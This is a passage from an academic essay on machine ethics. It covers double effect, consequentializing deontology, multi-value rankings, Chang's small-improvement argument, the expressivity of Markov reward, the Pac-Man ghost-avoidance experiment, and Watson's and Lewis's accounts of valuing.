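The last condition of double effect has a worse problem. The traditional doctrine weighs an action's good effects against its bad ones, but the model uses the value of the whole final state, including everything the action doesn't change. Suppose a bystander diverts a trolley away from one man and towards five people. With the same numbers, the final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the action fails. If the modeller also lists a hundred people who are safe at home, at +1 each, the final state is worth 96 and the action passes. No other condition rules it out, since pulling a lever is neutral, saving the man is a good goal and the five deaths are not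 a means to it. A better version would count only the facts that the plan changes. The utilitarian test avoids the problem because it compares final states, and the hundred people add the same amount to each.

People can tell from a single reason which bearer a machine is judging, even when the verdict does not reveal it. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) showed people a robot's judgement of the lever case and asked them to predict its judgement of the footbridge case. Some read that the man could pull the lever because doing so is "not inherently bad", others that he could because five saved lives are better than one. Among the 245 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, those who had read the reason about the action thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing. Both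 groups had read the same verdict, so the reason must have made the difference. The participants also had to guess that the robot would count pushing a man as a bad action. Most people would guess this, but they might agree less readily on whether a robot would count a white lie as bad.

### From moral rules to a rightful action

Lindner and colleagues apply one principle at a time. Cointe and colleagues wanted an agent that could use several principles together and could judge other agents in the same way as itself. Their judgement process has four steps:

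1. Awareness: the agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. Evaluation: it works out which actions it can take and which of them would satisfy a desire.
3. Goodness: it works out which actions are moral, using its moral values and moral rules.
4. Rightness: it tests the actions against several ethical principles, and uses an order of preference among the principles to pick out the rightful ones.

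The moral values and rules make up the agent's "theory of the good", and the principles and their order make up its "theory of the right". In the theory of the good, each value is associated with certain actions in certain situations. Generosity is associated with giving to someone poor, and honesty with not saying what one believes is false and perhaps also with telling the truth to someone who is mistaken. A moral rule then grades an action or a value, so that killing a human is "immoral" and being honest with a liar is "quite good". The theory of the right can overrule these grades. A starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket acts immorally under the rule against stealing, but some philosophers think the theft is acceptable, meaning permitted.

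The labels are a little misleading. Philosophers, including Hurka, usually take a theory of the good to be about states of affairs, but this one is mostly used to judge actions. A rule such as "Lying is evil" could just as well belong to a theory of the right.

The researchers' worked example comes from a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant. A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A and threatens to kill B as well if B does not cooperate. B can tell C the truth, lie or refuse to answer. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and also wants to avoid trouble with C. B knows three ethical principles, which give these results:

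| Principle | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what a moral rule or a desire supports | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid what a moral rule forbids | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Follow the doctrine of double effect | Passes | Fails | Passes |

B ranks double effect first and avoiding forbidden actions second. Lying fails the first principle and telling the truth fails the second, so refusing to answer is the rightful action. If B considered only double effect, telling the truth and refusing would tie.

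Some of these results are hard to accept. Telling the truth, which betrays A, passes the test of double effect, while the lie that might save A comes last. Cointe and colleagues do not derive the entries, but presumably telling the truth passes because it is not bad in itself, B does not intend the murder, and B's own life is in danger. Refusing also passes too easily, since C may respond by killing B. An action either passes or fails, so the process cannot account for how likely or how bad that outcome is. The researchers accept that their model has no degrees of rightfulness.

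In another example, an agent called Robin Hood judges Little John, who has given money to Peter. Robin believes that only Paul is poor and would have given the money to him, so he judges Little John unethical. When Robin adopts Little John's belief that Peter is the poor one, he judges Little John ethical. The verdict on an action can reasonably change with the beliefs behind it, but "unethical" seems too strong for giving money to someone who doesn't need it. Robin reaches this verdict because he counts any action he would not have chosen himself as unethical.

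### A care robot that could lie

A simple example shows how much the verdict can depend on the bearer. A patient asks a care robot whether her son is coming to visit today. He is not. The robot can lie, which will calm her, or tell the truth, which will distress her but leave her informed. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Action | Facts | States alone | Actions and states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
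| Lie | −8 | Calm +6 | 6 | −2 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | Distress −2, informed +1 | −1 | −1 |

If the robot judges only states, it will lie, because the state after the lie is valued at 6 and the state after the truth at −1. If it has a ban on bad actions, it will tell the truth, and would do so even if lying were valued at only −1 as an action or made the patient much happier. If it adds the value of the action to the value of the resulting state, it will also tell the truth, because the total is −1 for the truth and −2 for the lie.

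Lindner and colleagues never add the two kinds of number together, though that is an obvious thing to try. Adding them differs from a ban on lying because enough good can outweigh the lie. If calm were worth 8 instead of 6, the lie's total would be 0 and the robot would tell it. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends a moral theory with a similar structure, in which people weigh a principle like a deontological one against one like a consequentialist one.

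When the robot adds up the values of actions and states, telling the truth is acceptable, meaning permitted, because it is the better of the two options. But it is not good, because its total is below zero. If an engineer allowed only actions with a total above zero, the robot would have no permitted option.

The planning model's other tests give different answers again. The do-no-harm test forbids telling the truth, because it causes distress, and permits the lie, because it causes no fact that counts as bad. The double-effect test forbids both, because the lie is a bad action and telling the truth leads to a state worth −1. Someone who thinks the lie harms the patient could count her false belief as a fact with a negative value, and the do-no-harm test would then forbid the lie too.

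### Rewriting a ban as a ranking of states

The modeller can treat the lie itself in the same way. Suppose the robot judges only states, but the modeller adds to the state the fact that someone has lied and values that fact at −8. The state after the lie is then worth 6 − 8 = −2, while the state after the truth is worth −1, so the robot tells the truth even though no action has a value of its own.

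*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When a person blocks its way, the robot can ask her to move and then wait, or it can sound a loud horn. Sounding the horn makes it true that the robot has annoyed someone and, near an operating theatre, that it has done something dangerous. The robot judges these facts rather than the action itself. Its values require that the facts not hold in any state in the history, including those before the last.

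Consequentializing a theory that does not look consequentialist means finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise is ranked as so bad that no amount of anything else can make up for it. Two theories are deontically equivalent if they agree in every case about which actions are right and wrong. Brown lists Dreier and Douglas Portmore among the philosophers who claim that every moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, or something close to this.

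Even if a moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, that may not show that the original theory was consequentialist. Brown imagines asking a painter to paint a red house blue and finding that he has built a blue copy of it instead. Similarly, a consequentialist copy of Kant's ethics would rank possible worlds, while a Kantian may have no opinion about which worlds are better. The consequentializer can reply that "the good" just means whatever people ought to maximise. The Kantian does have a view about the good in that sense, but admitting this concedes very little.

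The definition also turns consequentialism into the claim that we ought to maximise what we ought to maximise. Brown argues that this claim is not empty, though it seems so, because it is true only if there is exactly one thing we ought to maximise. He compares it to a claim about phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were once thought to release. "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" sounds like a truism, but it is false because there is no such substance.

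### One killing that would prevent five

Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, someone else will kill five. Many people think you must not kill the one. If each killing counts −100, the outcome is worth −100 if you kill and −500 if you do not, so a ranking of states favours killing. Making each killing count for more does not help, because it increases both totals in proportion. Ranking killing as worse than every other kind of bad thing does not help either, since both outcomes contain killings. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that there should be as few violations as possible. A constraint instead forbids each person to commit a violation.

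To copy the constraint, the ranking has to place your killing one person below someone else's killing five. But this requires a different ranking for each person. Suppose that only you kill in one world, and only I kill in another. If we each had to choose between them, the constraint would require you to choose the world in which I kill, and me to choose the world in which you kill. No single ranking can put each of these worlds above the other. Philosophers call theories agent-relative if they give different people different aims in this way, and agent-neutral if they give everyone the same aim.

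The ranking may also have to be relative to a time. Suppose you could stop yourself from killing five people next year only by killing one person now. The constraint would still forbid killing that person, but a ranking that treated all your killings alike would favour it.

### The limits of consequentializing

Brown argues that a theory with a different ranking for each person is not consequentialist. On his definition, there must be exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and the right options in any choice must be the ones that come highest in it. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

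- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right in any choice that includes them both.

A constraint against killing violates agent neutrality. Absolute bans violate the second condition when they conflict. If lying and breaking a promise are always wrong, someone who has to do one or the other cannot do anything right. The principle from Asimov's law also violates this condition, since it forbids every option in the trolley cases. That principle considers only the harm in the states the agent could reach, so a theory that judges only outcomes can still fail to be consequentialist in this sense.

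Dominance rules out some theories on which an option only has to be good enough to be right. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead, the cut-off falls to 80 and both are right. No fixed ranking can give both results by always selecting the highest-ranked options available, because it would have to place the 100 above the 80 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

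One possible defence of agent-relative theories is that everyone ought to maximise the same thing, the good relative to oneself. Similarly, two runners both aim to win, although they want different people to cross the line first. Brown represents this idea as a single ranking of pairs, each consisting of a world and a person. But nobody has to choose between being herself in one world and being someone else in another, so we can change how pairs containing different people rank against each other without changing any verdict about what is right. If one ranking fits the theory, many others do too, but Brown's definition allows exactly one.

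This objection seems less serious than the earlier one about conflicting aims. If two rankings differ only in comparisons that nobody could ever face, it hardly matters which we use, and a consequentialist could drop the demand for a unique ranking. Brown says that he is not looking for the one true definition of consequentialism. He argues more convincingly that consequentializing a constraint means giving up the idea of a single good that we all ought to promote. That idea is a large part of what attracts people to consequentialism.

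Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Portmore and Brown that a consequentialist can accept constraints of this kind without giving up agent-neutral value. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology are already agent-neutral.

A care robot may act differently depending on whether its designer has it count every lie as bad or only its own. If the robot gave −8 to every lie, whoever told it, it would lie to one patient to stop two nurses from lying to theirs, other things being equal. A designer who wants the robot itself to be honest has to attach the number only to the robot's own lies. Two robots running the same program would then rank the same states differently, because each would count only the lies it had told.

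## Ranking options when several values apply

The care robot could weigh a lie against a patient's calm only because somebody had assigned numbers to both, which fixed how much calm makes up for one lie. Any agent that judges by more than one value needs some rule for combining them. People who agree on how honest and how kind each answer is may still choose different answers if they combine honesty and kindness differently.

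### Complete and partial rankings

A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of options, either putting one above the other or ranking them equally. It is partial if it leaves some pairs unordered. We normally expect both kinds to be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Suppose a hospital chatbot can answer a frightened patient in three ways, and we give each answer invented scores out of ten, first for honesty and then for kindness. A is blunt and scores (9, 2), B is tactful and scores (6, 6), and C is soothing and scores (2, 9).

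If only these two values matter, we can partially rank the answers without deciding how to weigh honesty against kindness. One answer is better than another if it does at least as well on both values and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. B dominates a clumsy answer D that scores (5, 5). Neither A nor C dominates D, because D is kinder than A and more honest than C. None of A, B and C dominates another. The chatbot therefore shouldn't give D when it could give B, but this ranking doesn't determine which of the other three it should give.

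### Weights, strict priority and minimum thresholds

A weighted sum multiplies the score for each value by that value's weight and adds the results. If honesty has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the total is w × honesty + (1 − w) × kindness. Under strict priority, or lexicographic order, a chatbot compares possible answers on honesty and uses kindness only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A minimum threshold rules out any answer that scores too low on any one value.

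| Rule | A (9, 2) | B (6, 6) | C (2, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | B |
| Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 6.9 | 6 | 4.1 | A |
| Strict priority for honesty | 9 | 6 | 2 | A |
| Minimum of 5 on each | Fails on kindness | Passes | Fails on honesty | B |

The weights do not have to be exact. B wins whenever the weight on honesty is between 3/7 and 4/7, A wins above that range and C wins below it. But we can't interpret a weight without knowing the scale it applies to. If someone rescored kindness out of 100 and kept the equal weights, C would win easily, though nobody had changed their mind about how much kindness matters.

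A weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose B is unavailable and the chatbot has to choose between A, C and D. D's total is 5 whatever the weights are, while the better of A and C always gets at least 5.5. So no choice of weights will select D, even though neither A nor C dominates it. A developer who wants an answer that is fairly honest and fairly kind can get it by requiring a score of at least 5 on each value, but not by adjusting the weights.

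Strict priority has a different problem, which is that tiny differences in the first value outweigh huge differences in the second. For example, it would prefer A to an answer that scored (8.9, 9). A weighted sum would make the same choice only if honesty had a weight of more than about 0.986, and a smaller gap in honesty would require an even higher weight, so no single weight works for every gap.

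*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that take several reward functions in order of importance. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximises the first reward. Among the policies that do this equally well, it learns one that maximises the second, and so on down the list. The paper gives Asimov's laws of robotics as an example of a task with this structure, since some of the laws matter categorically more than others.

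Lower-priority values affect the ranking more often when outcomes can easily tie on the higher-priority ones. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) treats each value as something that an agent either satisfies or violates, and sorts the values into priority levels. The agent scores each outcome at each level by subtracting the number of violated values from the number of satisfied ones. It then prefers the outcome with the higher score at the highest priority level where the scores differ. This combines strict priority between levels with a sum within each level, where all values count equally.

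Parker and colleagues give the example of Anna, a robot with five equally important jobs in a shopping centre, including watering the plants, emptying the bins and cleaning the windows. How many she finishes depends partly on Ben, a customer who may get in her way. If Ben behaves in one way, Anna finishes two jobs with her first strategy and none with her second. If he behaves in another, she finishes one with the first and two with the second. Anna can rank every outcome, but which strategy is better depends on what Ben does, so a complete ranking of outcomes may not rank the strategies. Parker and colleagues favour strategies that minimise regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. If we count jobs, Anna could fall short of the best result by one job with the first strategy and by two with the second.

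Minimum thresholds can leave several options or none. If the chatbot needed at least 7 for both honesty and kindness, it could not give any of its answers. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) has an example from Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. When Pac-Man eats a larger pellet, the ghosts become scared and he can eat them too. A "vegan" Pac-Man must never eat a ghost, but two scared ghosts may corner him so that he has to eat one. A designer who sets a minimum therefore also has to decide what the agent should do when no option meets it.

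### The small-improvement argument

All these rules assume that we can score the options, but some options may be too different to score. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang asks whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and how a duty to keep promises compares with a requirement not to cause unnecessary pain. Each is better than the other in some respects, but it is hard to say which is better overall. With her small-improvement argument, Chang tries to show that in some cases like these neither option is better, nor are they equally good.

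Suppose a donor can pay either to free a wrongly convicted man or to restore the sight of five people, and after long thought she doesn't find either better. The argument then goes like this:

1. Freeing the man is not better than restoring the five people's sight, and restoring their sight is not better than freeing him.
2. Restoring their sight and also giving one of them a pair of reading glasses is better than only restoring their sight.
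3. Restoring their sight and giving the glasses is still not better than freeing the man.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So, by 2, 3 and 4, freeing the man and restoring their sight are not equally good.
6. So, by 1 and 5, neither option is better and they are not equally good.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains that the argument begins with two options, neither better than the other, and uses a small improvement to one of them to show that they are not equal in value. Such options are incommensurable.

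The fourth premise is hard to reject. If two sticks are equally long, a third stick that is longer than one is also longer than the other, and goodness seems to work the same way. The second premise is also plausible, since the glasses help someone and harm nobody. Critics therefore concentrate on the first and third premises.

Some philosophers think that either one donation is better or the two are exactly equal, and that the donor can't tell which. On this view, she doesn't know that either donation is better, and she mistakes this for knowing that neither is.

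Others reply that the comparison is only vague. "Better" may have borderline cases, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with rather little hair is bald. It may likewise be neither true nor false that freeing the prisoner is better than restoring sight, and a pair of reading glasses is too small an improvement to change that. On this view, the first and third premises are neither true nor false. The argument requires us to deny that either donation is better, when we are justified only in not calling either one better.

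Chang argues that these are not borderline cases. One reason to agree is that we can settle whether a man is bald by deciding how to use the word, and little depends on what we decide. But a donor who stipulated that "better" applies to freeing prisoners would still wonder where to send her money. Someone who thinks these cases are vague can reply that borderline cases of "better" trouble us more than those of "bald" because we care more about what is better. This seems reasonable, so the argument does not clearly establish that any options are incommensurable.

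Even if it does, the options may still be comparable. Chang points out that people usually conclude that two things are incomparable because neither is better and they aren't equal. This assumes that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways of comparing them. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would make a similar mistake and conclude that equally good things were incomparable. Chang thinks there may be a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". This matters to her because she believes that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. If the donor's options are on a par, a justified choice may still be possible, though Chang admits that this leaves open how it would be justified.

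### Having to choose anyway

A donor can put off her decision, but a system that has to output one option cannot. If it scores every option, it will treat one of the two donations as better or treat them as exactly equal. If it treats them as equal, the donation with the reading glasses added will score higher. So no set of scores can make both the first and the third premise true.

Decision theorists make the same assumption when they require preferences to be complete. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish between being indifferent and having no preference. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana has made a judgement about the two, but someone who cannot compare justice with mercy has not. Completeness allows indifference but rules out having no preference, although some decision theories do without this requirement.

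A system could use a partial ranking instead. It would discard every option that is worse than another and then pick from those that remain, perhaps by tossing a coin, taking the first on the list or asking a person. We could not tell from one choice whether the system ranked the chosen option higher or merely picked it. We could learn more by repeating the choice with the reading glasses added to the sight donation. A system that had scored the donations as equal would always choose to restore sight, while one that used a partial ranking and tossed a coin would keep tossing it.

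Arbitrary picking can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the system plans to restore sight and give the glasses, then switches to freeing the prisoner, and then to restoring sight without the glasses. Neither new plan is worse than the one it replaced, but the final plan is worse than the first. The system can prevent this by remembering which plans it has dropped and refusing to adopt one that is worse than any of them.

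### Acceptable behaviour that no single reward fits

A reinforcement learning agent has to reduce its values to a number at every step. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is not a limitation, because we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the hypothesis fails for some goals if the reward can depend only on what is happening at the current step (a Markov reward).

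"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to behave in certain ways. Alice may begin with a set of acceptable policies, any of which Bob may follow. She then looks for a reward function that fits the set. The value of a policy is the expected total of its rewards from the starting state, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward function fits if all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. On a looser definition, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

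The simplest failure involves two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent starts on the left, and either action takes it to the other side. Write π₁₂ for the policy of taking action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and name the other policies in the same way. Alice accepts only the policies that take different actions in the two states, π₁₂ and π₂₁. No Markov reward fits her choice on either definition, which we can prove as follows:

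1. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 on the left, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards for the same actions on the right.
2. Whatever the agent does, it is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. The discounts for those steps add up to p = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). The discounts for the steps on the right add up to q = γ/(1 − γ²).
3. So the policy that takes action i on the left and action j on the right has the value V(πᵢⱼ) = p·xᵢ + q·yⱼ.
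4. It follows that V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = p(x₁ + x₂) + q(y₁ + y₂) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂).
5. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand side of this equation would be greater than the right-hand side, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that the reward is Markov, that each policy always takes the same action in the same state, that Alice compares policies by their discounted totals from one starting state with γ below 1, and that the actions don't affect how often the agent visits each side. The last assumption makes p and q the same for all four policies.

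Abel and colleagues say that the failure persists whatever the actions do to the agent's movements. A different proof shows why. If a policy is not the best possible from every state, changing its action in just one state can improve it from at least one state without making it worse from any other. Changing one action in π₁₂ or π₂₁ gives an unacceptable policy, so if either is not best from every state, some unacceptable policy is at least as good as it. If both are best from every state, then either action is best on either side, and the unacceptable policies are just as good.

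The equation also holds if we swap the acceptable and unacceptable policies, and this version can represent a requirement of impartiality. Suppose a program checks benefit claims from two towns in turn and can be strict or lenient with each. Its designer will accept either approach as long as the program treats both towns alike. No Markov reward for each town and action can rank the two impartial policies above the two partial ones. Rewarding strictness in both towns would make the program impartial, but it would also represent leniency in both towns as worse, which she doesn't believe. A single reward can therefore produce behaviour she accepts without expressing her criterion for accepting it.

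Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward fitted some of the sets. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method that finds a fitting reward for a given finite environment, or shows that there is none.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure in the two-state case to an assumption about time. A Markov reward works only if past events don't affect how much better one future is than another, except that a discount may shrink the difference. Alice's preferences break this rule because, on the left, she wants action 2 next if Bob has just taken action 1, and action 1 if he has just taken action 2. A designer can get round the problem by including the previous action in the state description and rewarding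 the agent for doing something different from last time, but the designer then has to work out in advance which parts of the past matter morally.

### Several rewards, each with a minimum

Another solution is to keep the states as they are and use more than one reward function. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each reward function a minimum total and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets all of them. In the two-state case, two reward functions are enough. Action 1 earns 0 on both, while action 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, and minimums of 2 for the first total and −8 for the second, the policies come out like this:

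| Policy | First total | Second total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 0 | 0 | Fails on the first |
| π₁₂ | 4.74 | −4.74 | Acceptable |
| π₂₁ | 5.26 | −5.26 | Acceptable |
| π₂₂ | 10 | −10 | Fails on the second |

In effect, the first minimum requires the agent to take action 2 often enough, and the second prevents it from doing so too often. A single total can't impose both limits if a higher total is always better.

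Miura proves that this method works for any set of acceptable policies, provided that every policy always takes the same action in the same state and that no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. The designer never needs more reward functions than there are unacceptable policies, but that may still be many, since even an environment with four states and three actions has 81 policies. The guarantee fails for policies that choose at random, because an unacceptable policy may be a mixture of acceptable ones, and a mixture meets any minimum that all the policies in it meet.

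Setting a minimum for a value can violate independence, an axiom of standard decision theory, as Bowling and colleagues illustrate with their own example. The axiom says that if B is better than A, then an even chance of B or C is better than an even chance of A or C. Suppose our hospital chatbot has to maximise honesty while keeping its average kindness at 5 or more. It will choose B (6, 6) over A (9, 2), because A is not kind enough. But tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of (5.5, 5.5), and tossing one between B and C gives (4, 7.5). Both averages are kind enough and the first is more honest, so the chatbot now prefers the coin toss that includes A.

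This preference looks odd because half the patients would receive an answer that the chatbot had rejected as too unkind. We could avoid the reversal by requiring every answer, rather than the average, to meet the minimum. A minimum average makes more sense for values that add up across cases, such as saving money, than for kindness, because a gentle answer to one patient does little to comfort another who received a brutal one.

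### Moral words and the parts of a learning agent

A reward function leaves open whether its numbers stand for duties, values or something else. In August 2026, Knoks and Slavkovik worked out which families of moral words make sense for which parts of a reinforcement learning agent. They include four families: deontic words, evaluative words, words for what is fitting, and words for reasons for and against doing something.

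| Part of the agent | Required, permitted, forbidden | Good, bad | Fitting, unfitting | Reason for, reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | No | Yes | No | Yes |

On their account, an action is good in a local sense if its reward is positive and bad if its reward is negative. An action can also be good in a wider sense if it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward, as a painful injection may be part of the best treatment. That policy also determines which actions are right. Because rewards come in degrees, they can represent an amount of goodness or the strength of a reason, but not a requirement or a prohibition.

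The local sense depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If a task never ends, adding 5 to every reward raises the total of every policy by the same amount and leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. But the same change can turn a bad action into a good one on Knoks and Slavkovik's definition. So the sign of a reward has moral meaning only if the designer has decided that zero stands for something morally neutral.

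Knoks and Slavkovik's main worry is that a single reward can represent only one respect in which an action is good or bad. An agent can use one number per action to choose what to do, but that number doesn't record the separate considerations. In the case of the drowning child, a reward of 90 for the rescue might be 100 for the child's life minus 10 for the broken promise, or 90 for the life and nothing for the promise. An agent with only the total could not explain why the rescuer owes her friend an apology.

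They also want the moral reward kept separate from the reward for the agent's own task. Otherwise, we cannot say that the agent did its task well but acted immorally.

### Pac-Man's learned constraint

This problem arises in a well-known experiment with Pac-Man. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to learn from examples what it should not do, and used a rule against eating ghosts as a stand-in for an ethical constraint. But the game encourages eating them. Knoks and Slavkovik report that Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing all the dots and 200 for eating a scared ghost, and loses 500 for running into a ghost that isn't scared.

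The agent first learned a policy for scoring as many points as possible. It then watched games in which Pac-Man obeyed the rule, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain that behaviour. From that reward it learned a second, constrained policy. Finally, it learned when to use each policy. A component called the orchestrator picks one at every step, and a setting controls how much it favours points over the constraint.

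Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for not using the constrained policy all the time. People may be good at demonstrating what to avoid but not at playing the game, and they may not have demonstrated every part of the task. Switching between policies also lets an observer see which one is in control at any moment.

The agent learned weights of +0.00284, +0.5507, −0.97059 and −0.23434 for the constrained policy. The third weight, for eating ghosts, is the largest in magnitude, so the agent had clearly learned the rule against eating them. Depending on the orchestrator's setting, Pac-Man either avoided eating ghosts or scored more points.

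Knoks and Slavkovik object that none of this gives the agent a moral reward function. The people or programs in the demonstrations were also playing Pac-Man, so the learned reward mixes the aims of the game with the penalty for eating ghosts. That reward therefore doesn't justify calling the constrained policy the moral one, or calling its moves right or wrong. Knowing that the constrained policy is in control doesn't help much either, because a move might serve to avoid a ghost or just to reach a dot.

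This criticism is right about the experiment as it stands, but the experiment would be fairly easy to fix. A designer could use only the weight for eating ghosts as the moral reward. Pac-Man could then get a perfect moral score by hiding in a corner, so he would still need the game's points to choose among the policies that never eat a ghost. This would give the moral reward strict priority over the points.

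### Values in a fixed order

Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have developed such an approach in a series of papers, which Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss. Their agents have a separate reward function for each value and rank the values in a fixed order of strict priority. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this approach to the Pac-Man experiment because each reward function can represent a different way in which an action is good.

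One of Knoks and Slavkovik's two criticisms concerns "achievement", the value that represents the agent's own objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count it as an ethical value and never put it first, but they don't require it to come last. Knoks and Slavkovik think it belongs to self-interest. If it ranks above a moral value, the agent will sometimes neglect that value to do better at its task. A delivery robot that ranked safety first, achievement second and courtesy third would push through a crowd whenever it could do so safely and save a few seconds.

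The other criticism is that the order never changes. A child's welfare matters more than a promise when the child is drowning, but Knoks and Slavkovik point out that in other situations the promise may matter more. An agent that always put welfare first would break a solemn promise to a dying man to spare a child a scratched knee. Always putting promises first would make it let a child drown because it had promised to be on time for dinner.

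A weighted sum can handle both cases, because it can count a life for far more than a scratch. But a promise made at gunpoint may count for nothing, however solemn it was, and a sum with fixed weights will get this right only if the designer has already given keeping that promise a score of zero.

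## What it takes to hold a value

Holding a value means being guided by it in judgement and choice, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that involves. An agent could treat a promise made at gunpoint correctly because its designer gave that promise a score of zero, without caring about promises at all. Similarly, a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because the till works it out for him may not be honest.

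### Four things that can come apart

Suppose a nurse has given a patient the wrong dose and nobody else knows. We can ask four different questions about her:

- Does she act in line with honesty? She does if she tells the patient, even if she tells him only because the dose is about to appear on his chart.
- Does she judge honesty valuable? She does if she believes that it would be good to tell him, and she can believe this and stay silent.
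- Does she want to tell him? She may feel an urge to confess, perhaps because she hopes he will admire her for it.
- Does she value honesty? This seems to take more than any one of the others, but it is hard to say what.

People can judge far more things valuable than they can value, because valuing involves feelings and motives, and people's capacity for both is limited. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being at all invested in them.

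### Watson on what we would defend

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. But he doesn't value his opponent's injury even slightly, so he sees no good in hitting him to weigh against the drawbacks. Watson also contrasts two men who reject sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him but sees some good in sex, so he regards giving it up as a loss. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by giving up sex.

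For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. Together with beliefs about the facts, these values lead the person to judge what to do, all things considered. Watson calls the considerations behind this judgement the valuational system, and the considerations that actually move the person to act the motivational system. The two must overlap a good deal, since we would stop believing that someone valued a thing if it never moved them to act in suitable circumstances. But they can differ, because hunger, fear and anger arise regardless of what a person thinks is good.

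Whether a desire expresses someone's values depends on its source. The object of the desire doesn't reveal the source, since a man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he needs nourishment or because he enjoys eating. Desires can also come from upbringing. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it, call it wicked and feel guilty about it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson denies that she values what she was brought up to want. By the same reasoning, a system that had learned from labelled examples to avoid lies and call them wrong would not yet value honesty.

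One difficulty is that a person can judge something good and not be moved by it. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that people in despair may see all the good they could do and have no will to do it. Smith replies that such people are to that extent irrational, so a rational person who judges an action good will have some motive for it. But he also discusses Philippa Foot's comparison with etiquette, where a person can know that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person, and not care. Recognising a norm is therefore different from embracing it, and the question is whether morality is like etiquette in this respect. Kubala reports that by 1987 Watson thought he had been wrong to equate valuing with judging good, because judging something good does not always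 motivate.

### Lewis on wanting to want

Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (reissued in 2009), defines a value as a thing of the right kind that we would tend to value in ideal circumstances. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. His test case is an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. The addict does not want to want the high, so he does not value it. He would like to want an ordinary, sober state of mind, so he values that, although he does not desire it at present.

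Watson had already objected to a similar idea of Harry Frankfurt's. A desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it is not clear why it should represent a person better than a craving does. The person might not care which of his higher desires wins. Frankfurt thought a person could settle the matter by committing himself decisively to one desire, but Watson found this arbitrary. Watson added that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

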